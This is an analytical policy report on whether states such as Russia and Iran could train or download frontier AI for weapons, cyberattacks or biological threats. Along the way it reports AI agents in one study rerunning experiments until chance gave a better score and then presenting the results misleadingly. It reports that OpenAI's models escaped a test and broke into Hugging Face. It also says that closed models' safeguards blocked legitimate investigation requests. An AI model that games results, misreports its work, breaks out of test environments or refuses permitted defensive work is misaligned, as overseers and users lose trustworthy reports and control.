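This explains well why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it does not rule out a dangerous military project. A weapons programme doesn't need customers, investors or secure property rights, and Graham's complaint was about commercialisation rather than invention. China also fits the argument poorly, because its companies make the best open-weight models despite one-party rule and courts that are not independent. China's private technology sector and domestic market are much larger than Russia's, so institutions probably explain only part of the difference.

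A state can also concentrate its few experts, as Russia seems to be doing. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* argues that Russia's "sovereign AI" is essentially military, with drones, logistics and cryptography as priorities. Most of this work needs much less computing power than a large language model, but money and parts are still limited. According to an anonymous supercomputing specialist, the FSB, Russia's security service, was to get its own machine for its cryptography institute, but after sanctions raised prices, the money covered only the one at Moscow State University. Concentrating experts also has a drawback in wartime, because engineers who work on drone navigation are not available to train language models.

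### Data that is hard to get

A shortage of text in the national language matters little for most dangerous capabilities. Programming and science depend heavily on English sources, and anyone can download large public collections. The shortage mainly affects products for the state's own citizens, including tools for propaganda and surveillance. DatologyAI's training data for Trinity Large targeted 14 languages other than English, including Russian and Korean but not Persian. About a trillion tokens of the multilingual text came from rewriting existing text, so synthetic data can partly make up for a lack of web text in a language.

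Specialist data is scarcer because companies and armies rarely publish the inner workings of industrial control systems, the results of weapons tests or records of failed experiments. A foreign model trained on the public web will contain little of this information, but a state may have its own archives. Russia inherited laboratories and scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme, and North Korea's hackers presumably have records of their own operations. Such collections are small by the standards of pre-training, so they would be more useful for fine-tuning a downloaded model than for training one from scratch.

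Some laboratory skill is never written down. Experienced biologists know what a healthy cell culture looks like and which step of a procedure tends to go wrong, mostly because they have done the work many times. This tacit knowledge may help explain why language models gave novices no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial. The need for it is a serious obstacle mainly for a state without experienced biologists.

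### AI agents as engineers

Published methods and free software already save latecomers much of the work. T-invariant notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main programming libraries for AI, remain freely available to Russians, as do Nvidia's drivers. A newer possibility is that AI agents could supply some of the expertise they lack.

In early 2026, AI agents were still poor at post-training models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small base model for a particular test. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1%. A later version of the paper gives 27.9% for the best agent. Agents could beat the developers on narrow tasks, and one trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version.

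By October, a team of AI agents had caught up with Alibaba in training a small model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 32 GPUs and a base model with 4 billion parameters. The agents chose the data, wrote training code and built on one another's results, with no research advice from people. After 104 hours and about $12,000, their model scored 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's version. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, it scored 48.2, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's.

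The experiment left out several difficult parts of the job. Alibaba had already done the pre-training, and stronger models had written much of the public data. People had built software that ran the jobs and recorded the results, and an operator dealt with machines that failed. All four agents chose the same data source within an hour and rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

A state does not need a closed model for this kind of work. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure how much of the gap between a base model and its developer's finished version an agent could close. They used four A800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

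| Agent | Weights | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 23.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a journal, a skill library and an evaluator | closed | 75.1% |

Better tools help weaker models too. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) raised the PostTrainBench score of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6 by giving the model ready-made routines for planning, preparing data and running training jobs.

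The agents' main weakness was judgement. In the 1,338 attempts that Lim and colleagues examined, agents changed their basic strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time, even when that strategy was failing. In one experiment, the agent accepted all 22 suggestions for adjusting its method and none of the 21 for replacing it. A single instruction from a person to switch strategy improved the result by up to 17 points. One experienced researcher could therefore be very valuable to a state with many agents.

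Agents also have trouble with new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, the better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gain. Even agents that knew the paper or had been given it could not match its result. This second failure matters more to a follower, which mostly has to copy published methods. Both agents in the first test repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then presented the results in a misleading way that a team without experts might believe.

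The evidence that agents can do pre-training work comes only from small experiments. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved compact training programs without human help during the search. These experiments give agents a score quickly, but a mistake in a three-month run can waste most of a state's yearly compute. Agents also cannot do physical repairs, such as replacing a broken optical module.

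AI agents ease a shortage of skilled engineers most for a state that adapts a downloaded model, because post-training is the part of model development they do best and hacking includes tasks that a program can grade. For a state that trains its own large model, agents can write code, prepare data and help diagnose faults, which might let a dozen good engineers do the work of several dozen. But the state would still need people with enough experience to choose the method and notice when the agents are wrong.

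## Estimates of when mid-tier states could train earlier frontier models

Published projections of when a state could train a given model mostly estimate when it could afford the final training run, leaving out staff and engineering. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made a detailed projection of this kind for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Enough time has passed to check it against events.

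### The CNAS projection

Scharre started from an estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million in 2022. He assumed that past trends would continue, with the number of operations a dollar buys doubling every 25 months and algorithmic efficiency doubling every 8.4 months. At those rates, a model as good as GPT-4 would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

Scharre also considered "hardware-restricted actors", who get every new algorithm but no chips better than those of 2020. Their older chips would make a frontier run four times as expensive in 2024 and ten times as expensive in 2027. Algorithmic progress takes about 28 months to offset a tenfold increase in cost, which is consistent with Scharre's conclusion that such actors would match frontier models two to three years late. This assumes that the restricted actor has as much money as the leader, which fits China,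 Scharre's example, much better than Russia or Iran.

Some of the later cost figures for these actors look too low. In Scharre's scenario, the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model falls from over $10 billion to about $50 million by 2030 through algorithmic progress alone. If the cost halves every 8.4 months, it falls 52-fold in four years, to about $190 million, and reaches $50 million about 16 months later. At that rate, reaching $50 million by 2030 would also require hardware gains, which the scenario rules out.

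| CNAS projection | What happened |
|---|---|
| First run of 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| Largest run of 2026 at about 2.4×10^27 FLOP | largest known run 5×10^26 FLOP |
| Frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| GPT-4's level for $4 million in 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, a better model, for $5.6 million |
| GPT-4's level for $250,000 in 2026 | no clear case; Phi-4 would cost about $1.3 million |
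| Restricted actors two to three years behind | China 7 months behind on average, Russia 1.5 to 2 years |

The date for Grok-3 comes from Epoch AI, which also lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The estimate of current costs comes from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. The $1.3 million figure for Phi-4 is based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the same price DeepSeek used.

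Scharre overestimated the leaders' spending and compute but was close on the cost of catching up, at least for 2024. The forecast for restricted actors is harder to judge because it assumed perfectly effective export controls, whereas China got large numbers of smuggled chips. Russia is a better test because it has far fewer good chips. Its best models lag by slightly less than the two to three years Scharre forecast.

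Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, illustrate the same trend by counting chips. If a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, an equally good one would take about 1,000 in 2024 at threefold progress a year. They want to know how small a data centre inspectors would have to monitor under a treaty, and that size keeps falling. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that a determined state "can always build last year's model" but gives no calculation for a particular state. Published estimates that name Russia or Iran seem to be rare or nonexistent, so the estimates below are based on figures from earlier sections.

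### How many chips GPT-4's level takes now

At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, which gives the earlier figure of 6,400 H100s for GPT-4. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), so 90 days is realistic.

By December 2026, developers had had 3.75 years to improve on GPT-4's methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the number of chips needed at that point is 6,400 / *a*^3.75.

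| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP for GPT-4's level | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5×10^24 | 480 |
| 3 times | 3.3×10^23 | 105 |
| 6 times | 2.4×10^22 | 8 |

Eight H100s fit in one server. If they were enough to train a GPT-4-level model from scratch in a term, many university groups could do it, and some presumably would have. By the same reasoning, Epoch AI concludes that if progress is very fast and easy to copy, then soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

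The figure of eight chips is only a rough estimate, because it comes from raising an already uncertain rate to almost the fourth power. The sixfold estimate has a range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that compute needs fall equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, because they lacked the data to test this. If the best new methods mainly help large runs, a developer with eight chips benefits much less from them.

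Part of the measured gain also comes from using stronger models to write or select the training data, and those models took compute to train. A budget of 2.4×10^22 FLOP limits model size as well. With the balance of size and data that Chinchilla recommends, it is enough to train a model with about 14 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens. Phi-4 has the same number of parameters and matches GPT-4's score, but Microsoft trained it with almost 40 times as much compute and a lot of synthetic data.

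The other two figures are easier to believe. DeepSeek-V3's training run would have occupied about 1,060 H100s for 90 days in December 2024. If the compute required fell by a factor of two to three each year, an equivalent run two years later would need between 120 and 265 H100s, within the range of 105 to 480.

### How long a model of 2026 would take

For a newer model, the question is how long a state with a fixed stock of chips has to wait until improved methods bring the run within its reach. If the model took F operations and the state's chips can perform S operations in one run, the wait is

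T = ln(F / S) / ln a

years. There is no term for better hardware, because a state under sanctions may not get any.

If a state can run 5,000 H100-equivalents for 180 days, S is 3.1×10^25 FLOP. By comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The state would need almost four months to repeat GPT-4's training run with the original methods. Lee estimates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta was already able to do 23 such runs per month a year ago.

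Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is a natural first choice for F because it is the largest training run with a public compute estimate. The state would wait about four years if the compute needed halves each year, two and a half years if it falls threefold each year, and a year and a half if it falls sixfold each year.

But Grok 4 is a poor measure of how much compute a capability requires, because a state that wanted to match it would copy whichever comparable model took the least. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. GPT-5 took about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

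The compute behind the best models of 2026 is uncertain too. According to Anthropic's disclosure, most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov infers that this group probably includes Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, but not Mythos or Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used 3×10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a higher figure of 1.3×10^27 FLOP, probably for Mythos 5.

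| Compute of the original model | Wait at 2 times a year | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (ceiling for most Claude models of 2026) | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 3×10^26 (guess for Fable 5.0) | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.3×10^27 (guess for Mythos 5) | 5.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |

The most favourable figures support the claim in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a state can build last year's frontier model. However, these estimates of the wait assume that the state uses all its chips for one successful training run and learns each new method on the same day as the leaders.

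### Dates for Russia and Iran

A more realistic estimate has to leave chips for experiments and failed runs, and allow time for new methods to arrive. Suppose that only half of the chip time goes into the final run, and that methods reach the state d years late. The wait, counted from the release of the original model, becomes

T = ln(2F / S) / ln a + d

Sber's record gives a rough estimate of the delay d for Russia. At threefold yearly progress, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3×10^24 FLOP should have been enough to reach GPT-4's level by November 2024, and DeepSeek released the model that December. Sber released GigaChat Ultra Preview, which used a similar design and about as much compute, 11 months after DeepSeek-V3, though one of Sber's closed models may have reached GPT-4's level slightly sooner. A delay of one year therefore seems reasonable for Russia. Iran has no comparable model, so its delay of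 two years is a guess.

The chip stocks are the estimates from the country sections, and training runs are again assumed to last 180 days. Russia has three cases: about 1,200 H100-equivalents, as implied by GigaChat's training; about 3,000, if Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs are older A100s; and 9,000, if they are H100s. Iran has two: 300, a realistic guess from its budget, and 1,900, the most the budget could have bought at smugglers' prices. Too little is known about North Korea's chips for a similar calculation.

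Each date in the table assumes threefold progress. The brackets give the dates for sixfold and twofold progress.

| State and chips | GPT-4's level | Claude Opus 4.6's level | Claude Fable 5.0's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 9,000 | already reached | 2028 (2027–2028) | 2029 (2028–2030) |
| Russia, 3,000 | already reached | 2029 (2028–2030) | 2030 (2029–2032) |
| Russia, 1,200 | already reached | 2030 (2028–2031) | 2031 (2029–2033) |
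| Iran, 1,900 | 2026 (2025–2026) | 2030 (2029–2032) | 2032 (2030–2034) |
| Iran, 300 | 2027 (2026–2029) | 2032 (2030–2034) | 2033 (2031–2036) |

Russia could thus train a model as good as Fable 5.0 around 2029 to 2031, and Iran around 2032 or 2033. Using all the rates in the table widens the ranges to 2028–2033 for Russia and 2030–2036 for Iran. The dates in the Opus 4.6 column may be somewhat late because they are based on the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

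These are the dates when a training run becomes possible, but a government would still have to take the chips away from other users. In Russia, it would have to persuade or force a commercial bank to give up most of its AI hardware for half a year. Iran, for example, may already have enough compute on paper to train a model at GPT-4's level, but there is no sign that anyone there has done so.

### What would move the dates

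The middle case for Russia assumes 3,000 chips and threefold progress, which gives a wait of 4.2 years after Fable 5.0's release in June 2026. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years |
| Russia loses half of its chips | 4.8 years |
| Only a tenth of the chip time goes into the final run | 5.6 years |
| Half of the training is reinforcement learning, at a quarter of normal efficiency | 5.0 years |
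| Chips in several cities work together at a 30% penalty | 4.4 years |
| New methods arrive two years late | 5.2 years |
| New methods arrive at once | 3.2 years |
| Distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold | 2.7 years |
| The chip stock grows by 49% a year | 3.1 years |
| The original model took 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 5.5 years |
| The compute needed falls 10 times a year | 2.5 years |
| The compute needed falls 20 times a year | 2.2 years |

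Russia might lose half its chips in another series of drone strikes, which would delay training by less than eight months in this calculation. The real delay would be longer, because an attack could also end a run in progress and damage the power and cooling systems. Losing half of the remaining chips in each of three years would leave an eighth of them and add almost two years, not counting repairs.

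How much compute a follower would need for experiments is one of the largest unknowns. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. That is many times the cost of a single final run. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that developers want to be sure the algorithm is right before they commit to a long run. A follower can skip many of the leaders' dead ends, so it could plausibly use half of its chip time for the final run, though an inexperienced team might use only a tenth.

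A given number of operations takes longer in reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP already includes post-training, but assuming that chips run at 40% of their maximum speed understates the chip time. The quarter efficiency in the table is only an illustration, and a team with good inference software would do better.

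Scher and Thiergart suppose that spreading a run across several cities, in 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, might cost 30% more than training at a single site, and they think a government would readily pay that. Each site can train on its own for a hundred or more steps before exchanging results, and can compress what it sends about a hundredfold. They expect that together these would cut traffic between sites about 10,000-fold. However, researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on small models. In one experiment, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than normal when sites synchronised every 125 steps, and worse still when they synchronised every 500.

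Nor does running the chips for longer help much. Epoch AI treats the length of a run as a question of opportunity cost, since a developer that starts early is stuck with older methods. If a run of t years must finish by a fixed date, its useful compute is proportional to

t × a^(−t)

which is greatest when t = 1 / ln a. At threefold progress, that is about 11 months. If the state extended its run from 180 to 330 days, it could start more than six months sooner, but the run would finish five months later relative to its start. The net gain is about seven weeks, and the longer run would be exposed to failures and attacks for nearly twice as long.

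Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, faster than the older estimate of 30%. If smuggling let Russia's compute grow at that rate, the wait would shrink by more than a year. Electricity is unlikely to prevent this, because 5,000 H100s need less than 10 megawatts. The warning in *Sovereign by necessity?* that power and cooling can take years to build applies to gigawatt data centres.

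At the fastest rates, most of the remaining wait is the delay in methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that compute requirements fall 20-fold each year, with an upper limit of 200-fold. Even at 200-fold, Russia would wait 1.7 years, one of which is the assumed delay. Combining the rows for fast progress and distillation would count some of the saving twice.

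### If the capability needs more or less than a frontier model

All these dates are for matching a general model, but a weapons programme may need something narrower. The smaller version of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which Iran's 300 chips could supply in around ten days. Iran has therefore probably had enough compute for such a model since before Evo 2 existed. The obstacles are suitable data and biologists, and better algorithms would not provide either.

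A dangerous capability can also require a better model than the yardstick, Fable 5.0. In an idealised calculation with the Chinchilla scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues find that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, a state that needed a model with half Fable 5.0's error rate would then wait another four years. Four years is closer to a worst case, because developers have often made models more reliable through post-training, which takes much less compute.

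Estimates of the compute needed to match a whole profession's skill are even less precise. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that about 10^35 FLOP would be enough to train a language model whose scientific papers readers could not distinguish from a human expert's. A state with 5,000 chips would need 20 years to reach that level if the compute required fell to a third each year. The estimate is of little use for setting a date because it is an upper bound, and models trained with perhaps a hundred-millionth as much compute already produce groundbreaking mathematics.

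### Training compared with downloading

For every level in these estimates, a downloadable model arrived long before either state could train its own. Open-weight releases were already fairly quick before GPT-4. Scharre counts 14 months until an open equivalent of GPT-3 appeared and seven for GPT-3.5, but 35 for AlphaFold.

| Level | Original release | First comparable download | Russia trains its own | Iran trains its own |
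|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2024 | by November 2025 | 2026–2027 at the earliest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 2028–2030 | 2030–2032 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 2029–2031 | 2032–2033 |

The downloadable models in the last two rows are GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on most cyber tests but did worse in long attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on one general index. Both may be weaker in real use than their scores suggest. But even if downloadable models that matched in real use came a year later than the table shows, Russia would get them about one to four years before it could train equivalent models itself, and Iran about three to six years before.

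If developers stopped releasing weights, the training dates would matter more, but only for capabilities beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5×10^27 FLOP. At threefold progress, with the same delays as before, Russia could match that model with its 3,000 chips about five and a half years after its release. Iran would need about seven years with 1,900 chips and almost nine with 300. Both countries could match it sooner by starting from weights they had already downloaded, since the best of those would be close to the 2026 frontier.

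## What a delay is worth

By the time Russia can train a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0, probably between 2029 and 2031, American companies will have had one for three to five years. If Russia downloads a comparable model instead, it will be only months behind. The value of either delay depends on how well other countries can protect themselves in the meantime.

### The case that late arrival makes a state marginal

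The leading developers encounter each dangerous capability first, so they and their governments have time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. A state that acquires the capability after this period has to attack targets that have had a chance to prepare.

The leaders also have stronger systems by then. In the earlier example with three budgets, when the mid-tier state reached the dangerous capability, the company that tripled its spending every year had 64 times the effective compute that capability required. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this advantage for defence, for example through security tools that detect attacks by weaker models. Even if models stopped improving, the leaders could run far more copies of them. A slight lead can decide a direct contest, as it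 does for traders who profit from being a fraction of a second faster than their rivals.

Fear of retaliation may also restrain a state. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small groups such as terrorists may be more willing than governments to attack critical infrastructure because they have less reason to fear retaliation. Russia and North Korea have had nuclear weapons for years without using them in war.

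### The case that it does not

Retaliation deters only attackers the victim can identify, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). A lead in AI also cannot undo some kinds of harm. A pathogen multiplies after a small release, and a cyberattack on the power grid can burn out transformers that take years to replace.

For this reason, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner 2025) distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government tracking how fast AI is advancing can watch the few largest developers, but one that fears engineered smallpox has to worry about everyone who can reach the level of skill needed to make it.

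The number of such actors grows every year. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor with a certain capability has a 1% chance of using it catastrophically each year, independently of the others. The yearly risk of catastrophic use is then about 3% with three actors and 26% with 30, since the chance that all 30 refrain is 0.99^30, or 74%. The leader's advantage reduces this risk only if it lowers each actor's 1% chance.

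Many uses of AI do not require frontier models. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that there are two races. For the United States and China, coming second is a strategic loss. Everyone else needs only AI that is good enough for tasks such as battlefield targeting and logistics, and can get it by adapting open models.

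Späth gives the example of the American military's Maven system, which uses Claude and helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Its use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. Even if a model had to write all those tokens, about 83 H100s running a DeepSeek-sized model could do it at the speeds LMSYS measured. Mid-tier states have that many chips, though they may lack the satellites and software that supply the data.

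However, what counts as sufficient depends on the opponent. Späth cites Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who says technological dominance requires being faster than the enemy at every stage. Späth also warns that although open models have kept catching up recently, this is not guaranteed to continue. If distillation stopped working, states that rely on downloaded models could be left behind.

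### Whether defenders can use the time

The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders can finish their work before the attacker has the capability. If defenders need P months to put a protection in place and the attacker is D months behind the leader, people are exposed for P − D months, or not at all if P is smaller than D.

Neither number is easy to measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that D can be shorter than the release lag of open-weight models, because a sophisticated attacker may find a substitute sooner by another route. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. P is the time until a protection is in use, which can be long after it is invented, and it varies between countries. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes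 that the same model can be an acceptable risk for a resilient society but not for a less resilient one.

### Cyberattack and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a head start. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes early finds including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have fixed both.

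Large organisations repaired their own software quickly. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The November figures in the table come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for tracking its findings. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith's (2026) copy of the dashboard's text, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

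| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports came in. The slowest step before patching is checking, because people have to confirm that each candidate flaw is real and write a usable report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably counts only flaws that have been patched.

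The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic may still count flaws that maintainers have patched without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Claude also seems to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

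Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability information, also found that Anthropic's records conflicted. In about early September, the dashboard showed 421 patches and the detailed ledger listed 202. By either count, maintainers had patched only a few hundred flaws by the time Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability Anthropic compares to that of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for not releasing its data and disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

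A patch protects people only after they install it, which Just Security says has for years taken organisations weeks to months. Releasing a patch can even help attackers, who can work backwards from it to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Aspen Digital's (2026) review of the months after Mythos Preview's release reports that attackers now exploit flaws on average less than a day after disclosure. The median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of known flaws, but that was partly because writing an exploit took an expert a lot of time.

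A delay of several months is very useful for browsers and cloud services, because they update themselves or have large security teams. Even several years may be too short for power grids and water systems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some software in these systems stays unpatched for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt the service, need an old version for compatibility, or bought the software from a company that no longer exists.

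Restricting access to the best models can also slow down defenders. Most hospitals, schools, utilities and foreign governments were outside Project Glasswing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face asked closed models for help with the investigation, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it introduced three levels for security professionals. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it also promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches to users.

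### Why biological defences take longer

Software defenders can search existing code for flaws before an attack, but vaccine developers cannot prepare in the same way for a pathogen that nobody has made yet. Once it appears, they have to design a vaccine, test it in people, and manufacture and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so even a vaccine developed at record speed could take longer than the lag.

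The attacker has a simpler job than the defenders, because one working pathogen is enough and it spreads by itself while they are still working. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses have no cure. A stronger model may not remove the attacker's advantage. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Although a better model can speed up the design of a vaccine, testing and manufacturing it still take time.

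Governments can introduce DNA screening sooner than they can develop a vaccine. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, and governments can control laboratory equipment. But screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it is better at stopping amateurs than states, because a government can make its own DNA or order it through a legitimate-looking institute.

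Measures that work against many pathogens are more promising against a state. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can quickly scale up production. These take years to build, but work can start before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Toner argued in 2025 that it should start immediately, because models were already close to helping novices make known pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested.

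### Limiting diffusion

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because attackers have the advantage, governments should restrict access. They would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They want to keep such AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. North Korea clearly fits this description, but Russia does not. For rival powers, they rely mainly on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage any AI project that seeks dominance.

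One proposal is for governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, and the chip's firmware could disable it if it crossed a border without authorisation. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and block malicious use.

Toner's main objection is that the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen similarly, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because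 enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Anyone can copy model weights, so they don't create a similar bottleneck.

This objection is strong against using chip controls to stop a state from using a downloaded model or training a small one, but much weaker against using them to limit how many agents a state can run at once. With a model as large as Kimi K3, 1,000 H100s can probably keep only a few hundred agents working on long tasks. Toner also accepts that export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, although they cannot stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement.

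### Using the interval to adapt

Toner prefers to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments would use it to strengthen defences, and could lengthen it by delaying open releases of new capabilities or by forecasting the dangers earlier. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation partly because restrictions also block useful work. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, makes it less useful to terrorists but also to scientists fighting disease.

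They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For attacks on infrastructure, avoidance includes agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and defence includes using AI to find and patch flaws. Remedies, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid, limit the damage after an attack succeeds. A backup generator works regardless of which model the attacker used, so remedies remain valuable even if the leaders lose their advantage.

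The main objection is that societies may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that some AI risks could cause irreversible damage before governments act. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Attackers would then not have to wait. Glasswing's backlog of reported flaws shows that a warning is not enough if few people are available to act on it.

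### Overseeing the largest developers first

Pilz and colleagues start with the companies that spend the most on compute, because these companies encounter most dangers first. Governments could require them to test their models and share the results, which would give everyone else more warning. Large clusters are also relatively easy to monitor, and cloud providers could check their customers' identities and stop harmful uses.

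In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) objects that this approach misses small, hidden and open-weight models, and models trained across many scattered machines. Kembery extrapolates a cost trend from the think tank CNAS and calculates that training a model like Microsoft's Phi-3 might cost about $83 in 2029, and no government could inspect every project of that size.

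Pilz and colleagues largely accept this, and claim only that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks for a time. Even after smaller developers escape oversight, tests of the leaders' models would still show what the smaller ones will soon be able to do. This warning helps only if governments use it to adapt.

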